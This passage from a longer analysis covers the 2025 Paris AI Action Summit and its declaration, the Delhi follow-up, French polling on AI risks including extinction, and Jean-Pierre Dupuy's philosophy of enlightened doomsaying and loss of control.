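Vance said that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead, as the French AI Commission had argued a year before. But he was referring to small American companies held back by large ones, while the French were referring to European companies held back by American ones. He also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, whereas Macron had urged European companies to buy European the previous evening. Wildeford doubted both versions of the argument because the largest technology companies were lobbying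 against AI regulation.

Macron answered after Vance had left the hall. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, as quoted in Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). In Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, he called for a "framework of trust" that protects privacy and creative work. He still agreed with Vance about red tape, according to the German broadcaster DW. According to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*, he drew three messages from the two days: it was time for rapid innovation, the world had to build trust, and governance had to be international. The second and third were missing from his speech to investors.

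### The declaration and the missing signatures

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the leaders' text, is about two pages long. It lists 58 states, though Estonia appears twice. China, India, Japan, Canada and Germany signed, as did the United Nations, the African Union Commission, the research institute Inria and a few companies and associations.

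The signatories set priorities such as narrower digital divides, open and trustworthy AI, less concentrated markets, good jobs and sustainability. They announced the public-interest initiative, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories on work. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, they praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on false information and transparency. Many of the same governments had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm and problems of control, which they neither repeated nor withdrew in Paris.

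Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, a minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that her government agreed with much of the text but found that it gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions" of national security. Downing Street denied any connection with the American refusal (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). An analyst at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he could not see what in the text the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The British objection was mainly to what the text left out, so his puzzlement is understandable. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

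The United States gave no official reason, as the *Law Gazette* noted. Observers suspected that the new administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. If that report was correct, France refused two of the three demands, since the declaration discusses AI's energy use and names the United Nations repeatedly. Leaving out existential risk would have required no concession from France, because its organizers had already left the subject out of their program.

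Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had also endorsed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign in Paris, according to Wildeford. France had wanted a wider circle of countries and got one, including China and many African states, but it lost the United States and Britain, the two governments with the most experience of testing frontier models.

### Critics and defenders

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* recounts that Max Tegmark said Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley Park, and that his Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration. Transformer had published a leaked draft of the declaration the week before. Stuart Russell described the draft as negligence on an unprecedented scale because it ignored catastrophic risks, but the final text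 was identical to it.

Campos and Touzet called the summit a successful fundraiser but a setback for managing AI risk. They remembered banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", but the summit kept its largest scientific report off the main stage.

Bengio was more conciliatory. Before the summit he said he fully supported the organizers' wish to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but he asked them not to drop the issue of loss of control in exchange. He thought the precautionary principle should apply because the harm could be so severe. His position is hard to rebut by citing the French list of present harms, because he accepted all of them.

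MacCarthy, by contrast, was glad that Paris had largely ignored fears he considered far-fetched. In his account, politicians had embraced the vague term "AI safety" in 2023 so that they could work on real dangers without endorsing or offending people who predicted extinction. He approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit, and regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the declaration. Some researchers who study discrimination and other everyday harms held similar views. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley Park summit, considered its focus on existential risk a serious problem. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns and gave politicians little they could act on.

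The summit tested the complaint that fear of extinction was crowding out present harms. If it was, those harms should have received more attention once that fear was gone, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of them "notably muted" in Paris. The declaration provides for observatories to measure effects on jobs and energy but places no new duty on any company, and its signatories did not agree to the model testing that MacCarthy wanted. Much of the attention that the French withdrew from extreme risks went to investment, and a good part of the rest went to the American vice president. One summit in an unusual month can't settle the matter, though, and critics of the Bletchley Park summit could fairly say that the Paris summit never tried their program.

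Governments created the Current AI foundation and started an international discussion of AI's electricity use, so Transformer went too far in writing that they had spent the week doing nothing. Wildeford, who was otherwise scathing, praised the foundation and thought French investment was good for France and the United States.

The critics also disagreed about the remedy. Campos and Touzet wanted later summits to have two tracks, one for frontier AI and another for AI's benefits. They cited a 1955 nuclear conference in Geneva, which let governments share knowledge about civilian uses and helped them begin talking about safety during the Cold War. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to cover every subject in one summit again. He wanted a separate process for extreme risks, among the governments with the laboratories and the technical experts. He partly agreed with the French, who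 had also decided that a world summit should be about something other than extreme risks, but France did not offer another forum for them.

### Paris or Washington

The summit's move away from safety began before the Trump administration, although the summit took place three weeks after Trump's return to office and Vance's speech dominated reports of it. Pouget wrote in July 2024, more than three months before the American election, that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision. He saw that vision as partly a response to the Biden administration, which had strongly supported the British summit. The working groups on the five tracks were already meeting that summer.

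Bouverot inadvertently confirmed the order of events at the hearing, when Michel Guiniot, a far-right deputy, asked whether the word "efficient" in the title of one round table was borrowed from Trump's new department of government efficiency. She replied that the organizers had chosen the titles long before the previous two weeks, and not for political reasons.

France therefore chose the summit's name and tracks, and chose to leave out loss of control, while Washington still favoured the opposite policy. But the change of government in Washington meant that no delegation from a Democratic administration came in February 2025. Such a delegation would probably have asked for a paragraph on catastrophic risk and a session on the promises made in Seoul, and France would have found it hard to refuse its most powerful guest. DeepSeek's success and the announcement of Stargate, both in January,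 also turned a program about useful AI into something closer to a race for money and chips.

Pouget had advised France to offer its own account of AI's risks and to keep to its earlier agreements, since going back on them could antagonize its allies. France offered its own account through its work on jobs, energy and the concentration of power, but it did not keep to its earlier agreements. Britain's refusal to sign was the sort of trouble Pouget had predicted.

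### From Paris to Delhi

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and kept most of the French design. It replaced "Action" with "Impact" in the summit's name and did not bring back "safety". It again invited governments from every continent, companies and civil society, and held a large product exhibition alongside the leaders' meeting. Safe and trusted AI was the subject of one working group out of seven, compared with one track out of five in Paris. In his Paris speech, Modi had asked for wider access to AI, especially in poorer countries, and this became the main theme in Delhi.

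Macron spoke there on 19 February. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he praised the public digital systems India had built for 1.4 billion people. His example was a street vendor in Mumbai who could not open a bank account ten years earlier and now accepts instant payments by phone.

The Delhi declaration was voluntary, like the one in Paris. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had not endorsed the Paris declaration.

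## What the French public thinks about AI risk

In March 2024, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission said people should not be afraid of AI, but poll figures it printed on the same page suggested that many were uneasy. According to those figures, 68 percent of French people thought AI development should be paused, compared with 79 percent of Chinese and 74 percent of Americans, and 77 percent of French people called AI a real revolution. Later polls also found majorities worried about AI, and in a September 2026 poll a majority saw a risk of human extinction. Some of these majorities are much firmer than others because pollsters asked very different questions.

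### The commission's figures

The figure on a pause comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the French insurer AXA in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter. Ipsos' *Future Risks Survey 2023* (2023) reports that 66 percent of French respondents agreed, 23 percent totally and 43 percent somewhat. The average for the seven European countries was 68 percent, so the commission probably copied the wrong row of a chart, though it copied the Chinese and American figures correctly.

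The wording of the survey matters more than a difference of two points. Respondents said whether they agreed that "there is a need for a break in AI and disruptive technologies research". AXA's examples of disruptive technologies were quantum computing, 3D printing, nanotechnologies and the metaverse, so some people may have agreed because they disliked one of those. The statement did not mention how long the break would last or what it would cost. The commission shortened the statement to a pause in the development of AI, and AXA (2023) announced that most people believed AI research "should be halted", which sounds more permanent than a break.

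The commission also quoted only China and the United States for comparison, which made support for a pause look more universal than it was. It left out Japan, where 38 percent supported a pause.

The 77 percent comes from an online survey of 1,000 French adults that Ipsos conducted for the consulting company Sopra Steria in October and November 2023. It does not measure fear, since people can look forward to a revolution. The figure also depends on which other answers were available. In June 2026 the pollster Elabe let people choose between a "real revolution" comparable to the arrival of the internet and a "real evolution" with less impact. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA* (2026) reports that 44 percent chose the first and 39 percent the second. Many who would have agreed with "revolution" probably took the milder word when Elabe offered it, which is more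 plausible than the French deciding in under three years that AI mattered less.

### What pollsters asked in 2026

Four French polls from 2026 cover most of this topic. Elabe conducted one for the Hauts-de-France region, and OpinionWay conducted another for the safety organization CeSIA. Ifop's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), conducted for the think tank Le Laboratoire de la République, deals with AI in the coming presidential campaign. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) describes the fourth, which Public First conducted in six Western countries for the news outlet POLITICO. The detailed French results appear in *IA avancée* (Levy, 2026). *法国调查显示公众对人工智能态度分化明显* (Luo, 2026) reports Elabe's result on threat and opportunity.

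The table also includes the 2023 survey for AXA and, for jobs, a European Union survey. Quotation marks show a pollster's own wording, in English or translated from French. The other entries paraphrase the question, based on published accounts.

| Subject | Poll and sample | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General worry | Elabe, 1–2 June 2026, 1,503 adults | Is AI above all a threat or an opportunity? | Threat 54%, opportunity 45% |
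| Democracy | Ifop, 16–17 July 2026, 1,000 adults | "In your opinion, is artificial intelligence…?" | A risk 40%, both a risk and an opportunity 38%, an opportunity 5%, neither 17% |
| Jobs | Eurobarometer, published in February 2025 | Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates? | Yes 66% (EU average) |
| Regulation | Elabe, as above | Strong rules even if they slow innovation, or rules that keep a balance with it | Strong rules 46%, balance 43% |
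| Regulation | OpinionWay for CeSIA, spring 2026 | Safety, rights and ethics first, or performance and innovation first | Safety 62%, performance 21% |
| Pause | Ipsos for AXA, 10 May–14 June 2023, about 19,000 adults in 15 countries | "There is a need for a break in AI and disruptive technologies research" | Agree 66% (France) |
| Pause | OpinionWay, as above | How fast should AI develop in France and Europe? | Slow sharply or pause 42%, accelerate 8% |
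| Pause | Public First, 13–15 September 2026, 2,094 adults in France | Suspend the most advanced models, or go on developing them for their benefits | Suspend 48.3%, go on 33.4% |
| Loss of control | OpinionWay, as above | Worry about losing control of certain AI systems | Worried 75% |
| Extinction | Public First, as above | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | At least moderate 62.3%, none 6.3% |

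The three results on a pause (66, 42 and 48 percent) come from different questions, so they do not show support falling and then rising. Respondents in 2023 could only agree or disagree with a break, OpinionWay's could choose among several speeds, and Public First's had to weigh a suspension against the benefits of continuing. In the two 2026 polls, where people had to consider an alternative, fewer than half chose to stop, but those who did still clearly outnumbered those who wanted to press ahead.

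French people worried about jobs long before anyone asked them about an AI pause. In a survey published by Futura-Mobility (2018), the most common spontaneous objection to AI, at 17 percent, was that it would replace people or destroy jobs. *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (Lévy, Reich and Ollivier, 2023) describes French opinion on AI at work as divided but mostly hostile. Macron and the AI Commission shared the worry about jobs but were more hopeful about new ones.

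The two results on regulation differ mainly because of the second option. Balance is easy to like, and 43 percent chose it, while far fewer people wanted to put performance before safety and rights. CeSIA has an interest in showing that the public wants more regulation, and its newsletter does not give the sample size. But its finding that only 8 percent want to accelerate is hard to explain by wording alone, and it contrasts sharply with Macron's promise at the Paris summit.

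### The extinction question

In the Public First poll, 26.6 percent of French respondents rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate, 23.5 percent rated it as significant, and 12.2 percent thought destruction was almost certain. Another 6.3 percent saw no danger, and the remaining 31.4 percent chose a risk smaller than moderate or gave no opinion.

The fieldwork took place just as Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for a slowdown. Respondents who had just heard their warnings may have given higher answers than usual, but without an earlier French poll using the same question, nobody can say how much higher. The result was not peculiar to France. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the American figure at about two-thirds, while Loupia notes that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

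"Moderate" also has no fixed meaning. One person may use it for a one-in-a-hundred chance and another for one in three. So the 35.7 percent of adults who called the risk significant or almost certain are better evidence of serious alarm than the full 62.3 percent.

The question also did not specify how AI might destroy humanity. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that escapes control, and others a war or a terrorist with a new disease. In a survey for Universcience, the public body that runs two Paris science museums, 74 percent said an AI could never win a Nobel prize, according to info.gouv.fr's *Les Français et l'intelligence artificielle*. If most people doubt that AI can match the best scientists, many of those who fear extinction are probably not imagining a superhuman machine. CeSIA's poll suggests the same, since slightly more people worried about AI helping to design chemical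 or biological weapons (78 percent) than about loss of control (75 percent).

Public First also asked why people inside AI laboratories give warnings. Of the French respondents, 49.2 percent thought they were sincere and 25.4 percent saw a marketing stunt. The second view, which matches Arthur Mensch's complaint about the marketing of fear, was more common among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2 percent.

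### Agreeing, ranking and answering unprompted

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Ipsos (2025) asked 11,000 adults in 11 countries whether they agreed with several statements about AI. On average, 60 percent were afraid of its impact on the world they live in, and 66 percent had confidence in the opportunities and solutions it would bring, so at least 26 percent must have agreed with both. The two views can both be reasonable, since a powerful technology can do great good and great harm, but either figure alone would misrepresent the people who hold both.

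In the same survey, 50 percent of respondents feared AI's impact on themselves and their family, ten points fewer than feared its impact on the world.

In the 2023 survey for AXA, people had to weigh AI against other risks by choosing five from a list of 25 and ranking them. A risk earned five points for first place, down to one for fifth. The public in the 15 countries placed AI and big data eleventh, although 70 percent of the same people agreed that research should be paused. In Europe, climate change, energy and pandemics led the public's top ten, and AI was not in it. A politician who looks only at support for a pause will overestimate how many votes depend on AI.

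How many people seem hostile to AI also depends on whether a survey lets them stay neutral. Elabe asked people to choose between calling AI a threat and an opportunity, and almost nobody was undecided. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which between 41 and 45 percent of people in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or "don't know" when asked about AI's merits. About 35 percent of people in continental Europe said AI already harms society, compared with half of Americans.

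Few French people seem to mention extinction unless a pollster brings it up. Ifop asked what images, ideas and feelings came to mind about AI in the 2027 campaign. General fear, rejection or loss of trust accounted for 35 percent of the answers, false information for 18 percent and manipulation of the vote for 15 percent. None of Ifop's categories concerned human survival. This is weak evidence, because a question about an election tends to produce answers about elections. The 2018 survey asked about AI in general, and people mentioned jobs, dependence on machines and misuse. But that survey predates ChatGPT, and people might answer differently today.

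### Panels and open consultations

Most of these polls rely on online panels. A polling company recruits people willing to answer surveys, then selects respondents to match the population by sex, age, occupation and region. This corrects for many differences, but people who join a panel are still at ease online, which matters in a survey about digital technology. For Arcep's *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), an official survey of digital habits, the research centre CREDOC combined internet and telephone interviews to correct this bias. Even so, 22 percent of the French respondents in Public First's online sample never used AI.

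The AI Commission invited the public to contribute through Agora, a government app, and received 6,917 responses, which its report rounds to 7,000 contributors. That is more people than in any of the French samples in the table, but the participants selected themselves, and a larger number of responses does not correct that bias. If 30 percent of the population is enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are twice as likely as others to respond, they will make up 46 percent of the responses however many people take part.

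The commission wrote that the consultation had helped to make its proposals timely, realistic and pragmatic, but did not claim to have measured public opinion with it. This was a reasonable way to use a consultation, because it can bring up a problem that no pollster thought to ask about.

Before the Paris summit, more than 10,000 people took part in a citizens' consultation run by the French civic platform Make.org and its partners, suggesting ideas for AI and voting on other people's suggestions. A proposal supported by people who disagree about much else may be a good basis for policy. But the votes can't be used to estimate what share of French adults supports it, because people without an interest in AI had little reason to visit the site. The state's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, ran another open consultation from 9 December 2025 to 12 January 2026 and used it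 to set priorities for its own work, which is a better use of a consultation than estimating national opinion.

### Leaders, experts and voters

No published survey appears to have put these questions to French ministers, deputies and company founders, so the evidence for a gap between the public and the elite comes from comparing the public's poll answers with the elite's speeches, reports and budgets. These are different kinds of evidence, since a minister who never mentions extinction in public might still call the risk moderate in an anonymous poll, and a citizen who gives the same answer might not want any tax money spent on it.

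The 2023 survey for AXA is a partial substitute, because Ipsos put the statement about a break to 3,226 risk experts as well as to the public. In France, 40 percent of the experts agreed, the lowest share in any country, compared with 66 percent of the public. This 26-point lead in public support was the largest such lead among the ten countries with results for both groups. Germany came next with 20 points, and in the United States the difference was 15. In Japan, the experts were much more in favor of a break than the public.

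The experts surveyed were mostly AXA's own staff, clients and brokers, to whom the company had sent a link. They know about insurance and business risk, but few of them are likely to have advised Macron on AI. The survey still suggests that skepticism about a pause was common among French business professionals in 2023, beyond the few people who sat on the AI Commission.

Experts worldwide ranked AI fourth among the 25 risks, seven places higher than the public did, and European experts also ranked it fourth. Among experts who chose AI as a top risk, the most common main concern, named by 34 percent, was that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yet experts were less supportive of a pause than the public. Evidence that French leaders reject a pause therefore reveals little about how dangerous they think AI is.

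French people with more education are somewhat more optimistic about AI. In April 2023, Cluster17 (2023) found that 8 percent of French people described AI as progress for humanity, compared with 15 percent of those with at least five years of higher education.

Many of Macron's own supporters were more cautious about AI than he was. In September 2026, 50.6 percent of voters for his coalition, Ensemble, wanted to suspend work on the most advanced models, compared with 55.8 percent of voters for the left-wing alliance and 48.4 percent for the National Rally. France's emphasis on speed did not come from pressure from the president's voters.

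The public was far more divided over whether France should accept falling behind, the question that mattered most to Macron. To make AI safer and more responsible, 42.6 percent would accept France losing ground and 40.2 percent would not, a statistical tie in a sample of about 2,000. In Britain and Canada, about 53 percent would accept a delay. The French split gives the country's leaders a better democratic defence than the other polls do, because many people who like the idea of a pause apparently stop liking it when their own country would fall behind. Half of French men refused to fall behind, compared with 31 percent of women, so a largely male group of decision-makers and founders might lean that way.

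The gap between leaders and the public may have been shrinking by October 2026. In *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, which introduces a seven-country survey by the communications consultancy FGS Global, Putois (2026) wrote that political decision-makers had traditionally been more favorable to AI than the public but were now turning against it.

### A specific danger or technology in general

These polls could mean that the French public sees a danger in AI that its leaders dismiss, or that people distrust new technology in general and AI is only the latest example. The AI Commission leaned towards the second reading when it presented the poll figures alongside past fears of trains and electricity.

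Some evidence supports the commission. In the 2023 survey for AXA, 52 percent of French respondents agreed that technological advances create more risks than they solve, the highest share among the seven European countries and 14 points above Germany. A general dislike of technology would lead more people to want a pause in research, whatever they know about AI.

France led Europe in suspicion of technology but came fifth out of seven in wanting a break, which suggests that this suspicion isn't the main explanation. Britain and Spain were less suspicious but more favorable to a break, at 73 percent each. At least 14 percent of the French sample wanted a break without agreeing that technology creates more risks than it solves. *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Gérard, Reich and Riedler, 2025) found that French people thought digital technology had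 been good for companies and society on the whole, but were more divided about AI. Google, one of the study's sponsors, had more reason to welcome the first result than the second.

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, saw the Public First results as a typical technology panic. He thought people's fear of AI had outpaced their experience with it, and he expected their experience to catch up. The age differences in Ifop's poll partly support his view. Among people aged 65 and over, 47 percent saw AI as a risk to democracy, compared with 30 percent of those aged 18 to 24. Five percent of the older group trusted the political information AI produces, compared with 34 percent of people under 35.

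His explanation does not fit these same young people well. They use AI more than their elders do and are readier to believe what it tells them about politics. Yet in the Public First poll, where only 4.8 percent of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, 55.3 percent wanted to pause work on stronger models, more than in any other age group. Ifop found that 65 percent of that age group would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who openly used AI in a campaign, against 45 percent of all adults.

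## Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying applied to AI

When pollsters ask, most French people say they see some risk that AI will destroy humanity, but few seem to mention it unprompted. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has written for more than twenty years about a similar gap, between knowing that a catastrophe is coming and believing it. His remedy, enlightened doomsaying, is to treat a future catastrophe as certain so that people act to prevent it. He set it out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002) and developed it in later work on nuclear war.

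Dupuy is an emeritus professor at the École polytechnique, which trains many French engineers and senior officials, and teaches at Stanford. In a review of Dupuy's 2002 book for the French journal *Futuribles*, Delannoy traces its first inspiration to Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, and to the idea that the modern model of development contains the causes of its own destruction. Dupuy's work is a counterexample to the view that fear of extinction is foreign to France, although he borrowed warnings from the British astronomer Martin Rees and the American computer scientist Bill Joy.

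### Knowing without believing

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy says the real obstacle to preventing a catastrophe is that people can't believe the worst will happen, even when they have every reason to expect it. Governments often blame delay on scientific uncertainty, which he calls an alibi at most. His example is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who until August 1914 thought war with Germany both probable and impossible, and then marveled at how easily it had become real. Once a catastrophe has happened, people soon treat it as part of the normal order. If they prevent it, it never becomes real to them and the effort looks wasted. After programmers repaired computers before 1 January 2000, many people concluded from the quiet night that the millennium bug had been a hoax.

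Dupuy also cites the English researcher David Fleming, who found that communities tend to recognize a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. That might help explain why the AI Commission wrote much more about jobs, for which governments have familiar remedies, than about loss of control. But the commission also had more evidence about jobs.

Dupuy's diagnosis that people fail to believe what they know applies only to those who already know that a catastrophe is coming. Climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, and nobody doubts that nuclear weapons work, but AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. The diagnosis therefore doesn't fit LeCun, who thinks the danger is not serious.

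### Jonas's rule and Anders's Noah

Dupuy took much of his ethics from Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1979. Jonas thought that when forecasts about a powerful technology disagree, people should give more weight to the worse one, even if it is less probable. He argued that nobody has the right to risk humanity's existence the way a gambler risks his own money.

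Jonas also defended prophets whose disasters never come. The prophet speaks to prevent the disaster, so it is unjust to mock him afterwards. Dupuy quotes Jonas in English translation in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." This defense is fair when people heeded the warning, but it can also protect a bad prophet from ever admitting a mistake, since anyone can say that a disaster failed to arrive because of the warning. To tell the two cases apart, we have to find out what people did differently. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) complains that the "collapsologists", French writers who expect industrial civilization to collapse, accept Jonas's formula but quote it incompletely.

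Dupuy took a parable from Günther Anders, a German philosopher of the nuclear age who had studied with Jonas. In it, Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a person mourning a child or a wife may wear, and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he answers that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. He has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to mourn them after the flood. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false."

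Noah speaks of the flood as something that will already have happened. This persuades the carpenter, whom years of forecasts had not moved, even though Noah gives the crowd no new information about the weather. Dupuy built his theory of time around this change of tense.

### Two pictures of time

Most people think of the future as a tree that branches each time somebody makes a choice. Dupuy calls this "occurring time". In this picture, a warning is not strictly a prediction, because it describes a branch that people can still avoid. A radio station, for example, reports heavy traffic in the hope that drivers will take another road. Dupuy objects that the tree always has a branch on which things turn out well, so people never feel that they have to act.

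In Dupuy's alternative, projected time, people take the future as fixed and ask which future would still happen if it were announced. Suppose a forecaster tells drivers what share of them will use the coast road. If she announces 80 percent, many drivers avoid the road and only 20 percent use it. If she announces 20 percent, 50 percent use it. If she announces 40 percent, 40 percent use it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. The forecaster finds it by accounting for how drivers react to her forecast.

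Dupuy's best example of projected time is French economic planning after the Second World War under Pierre Massé. The planners consulted companies and unions to find an image of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to invest in, and their investment made the image come true. Macron's announcement of 109 billion euros in AI investment on the eve of the Paris summit worked similarly. If investors believe that France will be a center of AI, they build the data centers that make it one.

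Projected time does not require later events to cause earlier ones. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, explain this with Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque one holds either a million or nothing. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if he foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Some people take both boxes, because the million is already there or not and the transparent box adds a thousand either way. Others take only the opaque box, reasoning that if they were going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. The three consider both kinds of player rational. The players disagree about whether the past would have been different if they had chosen differently.

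The difference can make cooperation possible. In one of their games, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. In the usual analysis Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses and both get 0. If Peter can foresee what Mary will do, cheating can't be the outcome, because he would have seen it coming and refused. Mary therefore cooperates. Fourny and colleagues proved that every finite game with all moves visible and no ties between payoffs has exactly one such outcome, and that no other outcome would be better for all the players. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends a version of the idea to games in which players can't see every move.

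### A threat nobody would carry out

Dupuy's main test case is nuclear deterrence. The following payoffs are an illustration of the problem and do not come from him.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, then surrender | 1 | −1 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −10 | −10 |

The defender threatens to retaliate. Game theorists check such a threat by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back. After an attack, the defender can surrender and lose 1 or retaliate and lose 10, so a rational defender surrenders. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields 1 and peace yields 0. The threat is empty because nobody would want to carry it out after an attack. Dupuy (2010) makes the same point in *Penser les événements extrêmes* by asking which head of state, with only a devastated country left to defend, would risk ending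 the human adventure for revenge.

One way to make a nuclear threat credible is to seem insane. Inference's *mad made world*, an essay adapted from Dupuy's French, cites Richard Nixon, who wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was too angry to restrain. Other strategists dropped the threat and argued that the existence of the weapons alone was enough to deter an attack. The American philosopher David Lewis compared a nuclear power to a tiger, which people leave alone without asking about its intentions. Dupuy thinks this theory, known as existential deterrence, is the only one that might work, and that it needs projected time.

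In projected time, the attacker asks whether retaliation is part of the future, rather than whether the defender would want to retaliate. If everyone knows that it is, the attacker doesn't attack, since 0 is better than −10. The retaliation then never happens, so this future can't be the fixed point. Peace can't be the fixed point either. In projected time, an event that never happens was never possible, so if everyone knows there will be peace, the attacker has no retaliation to fear and gains by attacking. The only fixed point is attack followed by surrender, which both sides would still choose after hearing it announced. The elimination method that Fourny and colleagues use for Peter and Mary gives the same result here.

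A fixed future alone therefore doesn't save deterrence. Dupuy reached this conclusion by a different route, arguing that perfect deterrence is self-refuting. Courts deter burglars by publicly punishing some of them. A nuclear threat that worked perfectly would never be carried out, so the other side would have no proof that it was real.

### A small weight that never disappears

The doomsayer has the same problem. If he convinces people that a catastrophe is certain and they prevent it, the catastrophe was never part of the future and his prophecy was false. If they know this in advance, they have no reason to believe him.

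Dupuy's solution is to give the catastrophe a small, nonzero weight, ε (epsilon). The doomsayer should describe a future terrible and credible enough to make people prevent it, and then add "barring an accident." Deterrence works with probability 1 − ε only because it fails with probability ε. If ε were zero, it would not work at all. Dupuy considers the accident a real part of the future, as a slip of the pen is part of a written page. He describes the future as a superposition of disaster and its absence, like the states in quantum mechanics.

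Dupuy cites near misses as evidence. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said that humanity had come within inches of nuclear war twenty or thirty times and had been lucky. Dupuy argues that these near misses, which many people would call failures of deterrence, made deterrence effective because they kept the catastrophe close enough for leaders to believe in it.

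That is plausible psychology, but it doesn't require a fixed future. Suppose instead that the future can branch, and the attacker thinks the defender might retaliate out of anger, confusion or a technical fault. With the payoffs above, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds one in eleven, because the risk of losing 10 then outweighs the likely gain of 1. The American strategist Thomas Schelling gave this explanation of threats that leave something to chance in 1960. Dupuy rejects this reading because projected time has no branches, and the accident is already part of the future. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2004), in *Living with Uncertainty*, add that the weight is not the objective probability of the catastrophe. But then it is unclear what the weight measures, or why a tiny one should frighten anybody.

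The prophet also faces an awkward choice. If he says that disaster will come, he is probably wrong when ε is small. If he says that it will come only through an accident, he is describing a risk, which is what people had already failed to take seriously. Dupuy answers in *The War That Must Not Occur* that people can regard the catastrophe as necessary and still postpone it forever, but it is hard to see how an event that never happens could be necessary.

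If catastrophe has any weight above zero, it also becomes more likely each time the danger recurs. If each of thirty near misses had a 2 percent chance of ending in war, humanity had a 55 percent chance of getting through them all. At 10 percent each, it had a 4 percent chance. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that small errors would ruin long answers from language models. Dupuy is aware of the problem and expects luck to run out one day. His solution therefore works better as a rule never to regard the danger as over than as a description of the future.

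### From von Neumann's automata to language models

Before he wrote about doomsaying, Dupuy was a historian of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that began in the 1940s. Through that work he came to a different idea of loss of control from Bengio's and Russell's. In their 2004 paper, he and Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher, wrote about nanotechnology and its expected convergence with biology, computing and cognitive science. They traced the ambition behind it to a 1948 lecture at Caltech by the mathematician John von Neumann.

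Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simple artificial neurons could compute any behavior that could be fully described in a finite number of words. Von Neumann objected that some behavior, such as seeing that two pictures resemble each other, might have no description shorter than the network that produces it. Above a certain level of complexity, building a machine would be easier than describing what it does. He expected the builders of such machines to one day feel as helpless before them as people do before complicated natural phenomena.

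Dupuy and Grinbaum concluded that future engineers would measure their success by how much their creations surprised them. People would lose control of their inventions "neither by error nor by terror" but "by design". Bengio and Russell fear that a developer will specify a goal badly, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum feared that developers would deliberately start processes they could not govern, because a process that obeyed them completely would not do what they wanted.

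This has held up well as a description of language models, since developers still have to test a model to find out what it does. The paper was less accurate about its main subject, because the convergence of nanotechnology and biology has changed far less than its promoters promised. A system can also surprise its developers without escaping their control. A chess program surprises its programmers in every game, and they can still switch it off.

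Neither Dupuy nor Grinbaum is known for applying projected time to today's AI systems. Dupuy's January 2023 list of technologies that might escape their inventors' control included nanobiotechnology, synthetic biology and the editing of human genes, but not AI. Grinbaum, who works on the ethics of AI at the CEA, a public research body, has taken a more conventional approach to prevention that does not require treating the future as fixed. In a 2023 paper, he and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed extending to language models the special oversight that governments apply to biological research with dangerous uses.

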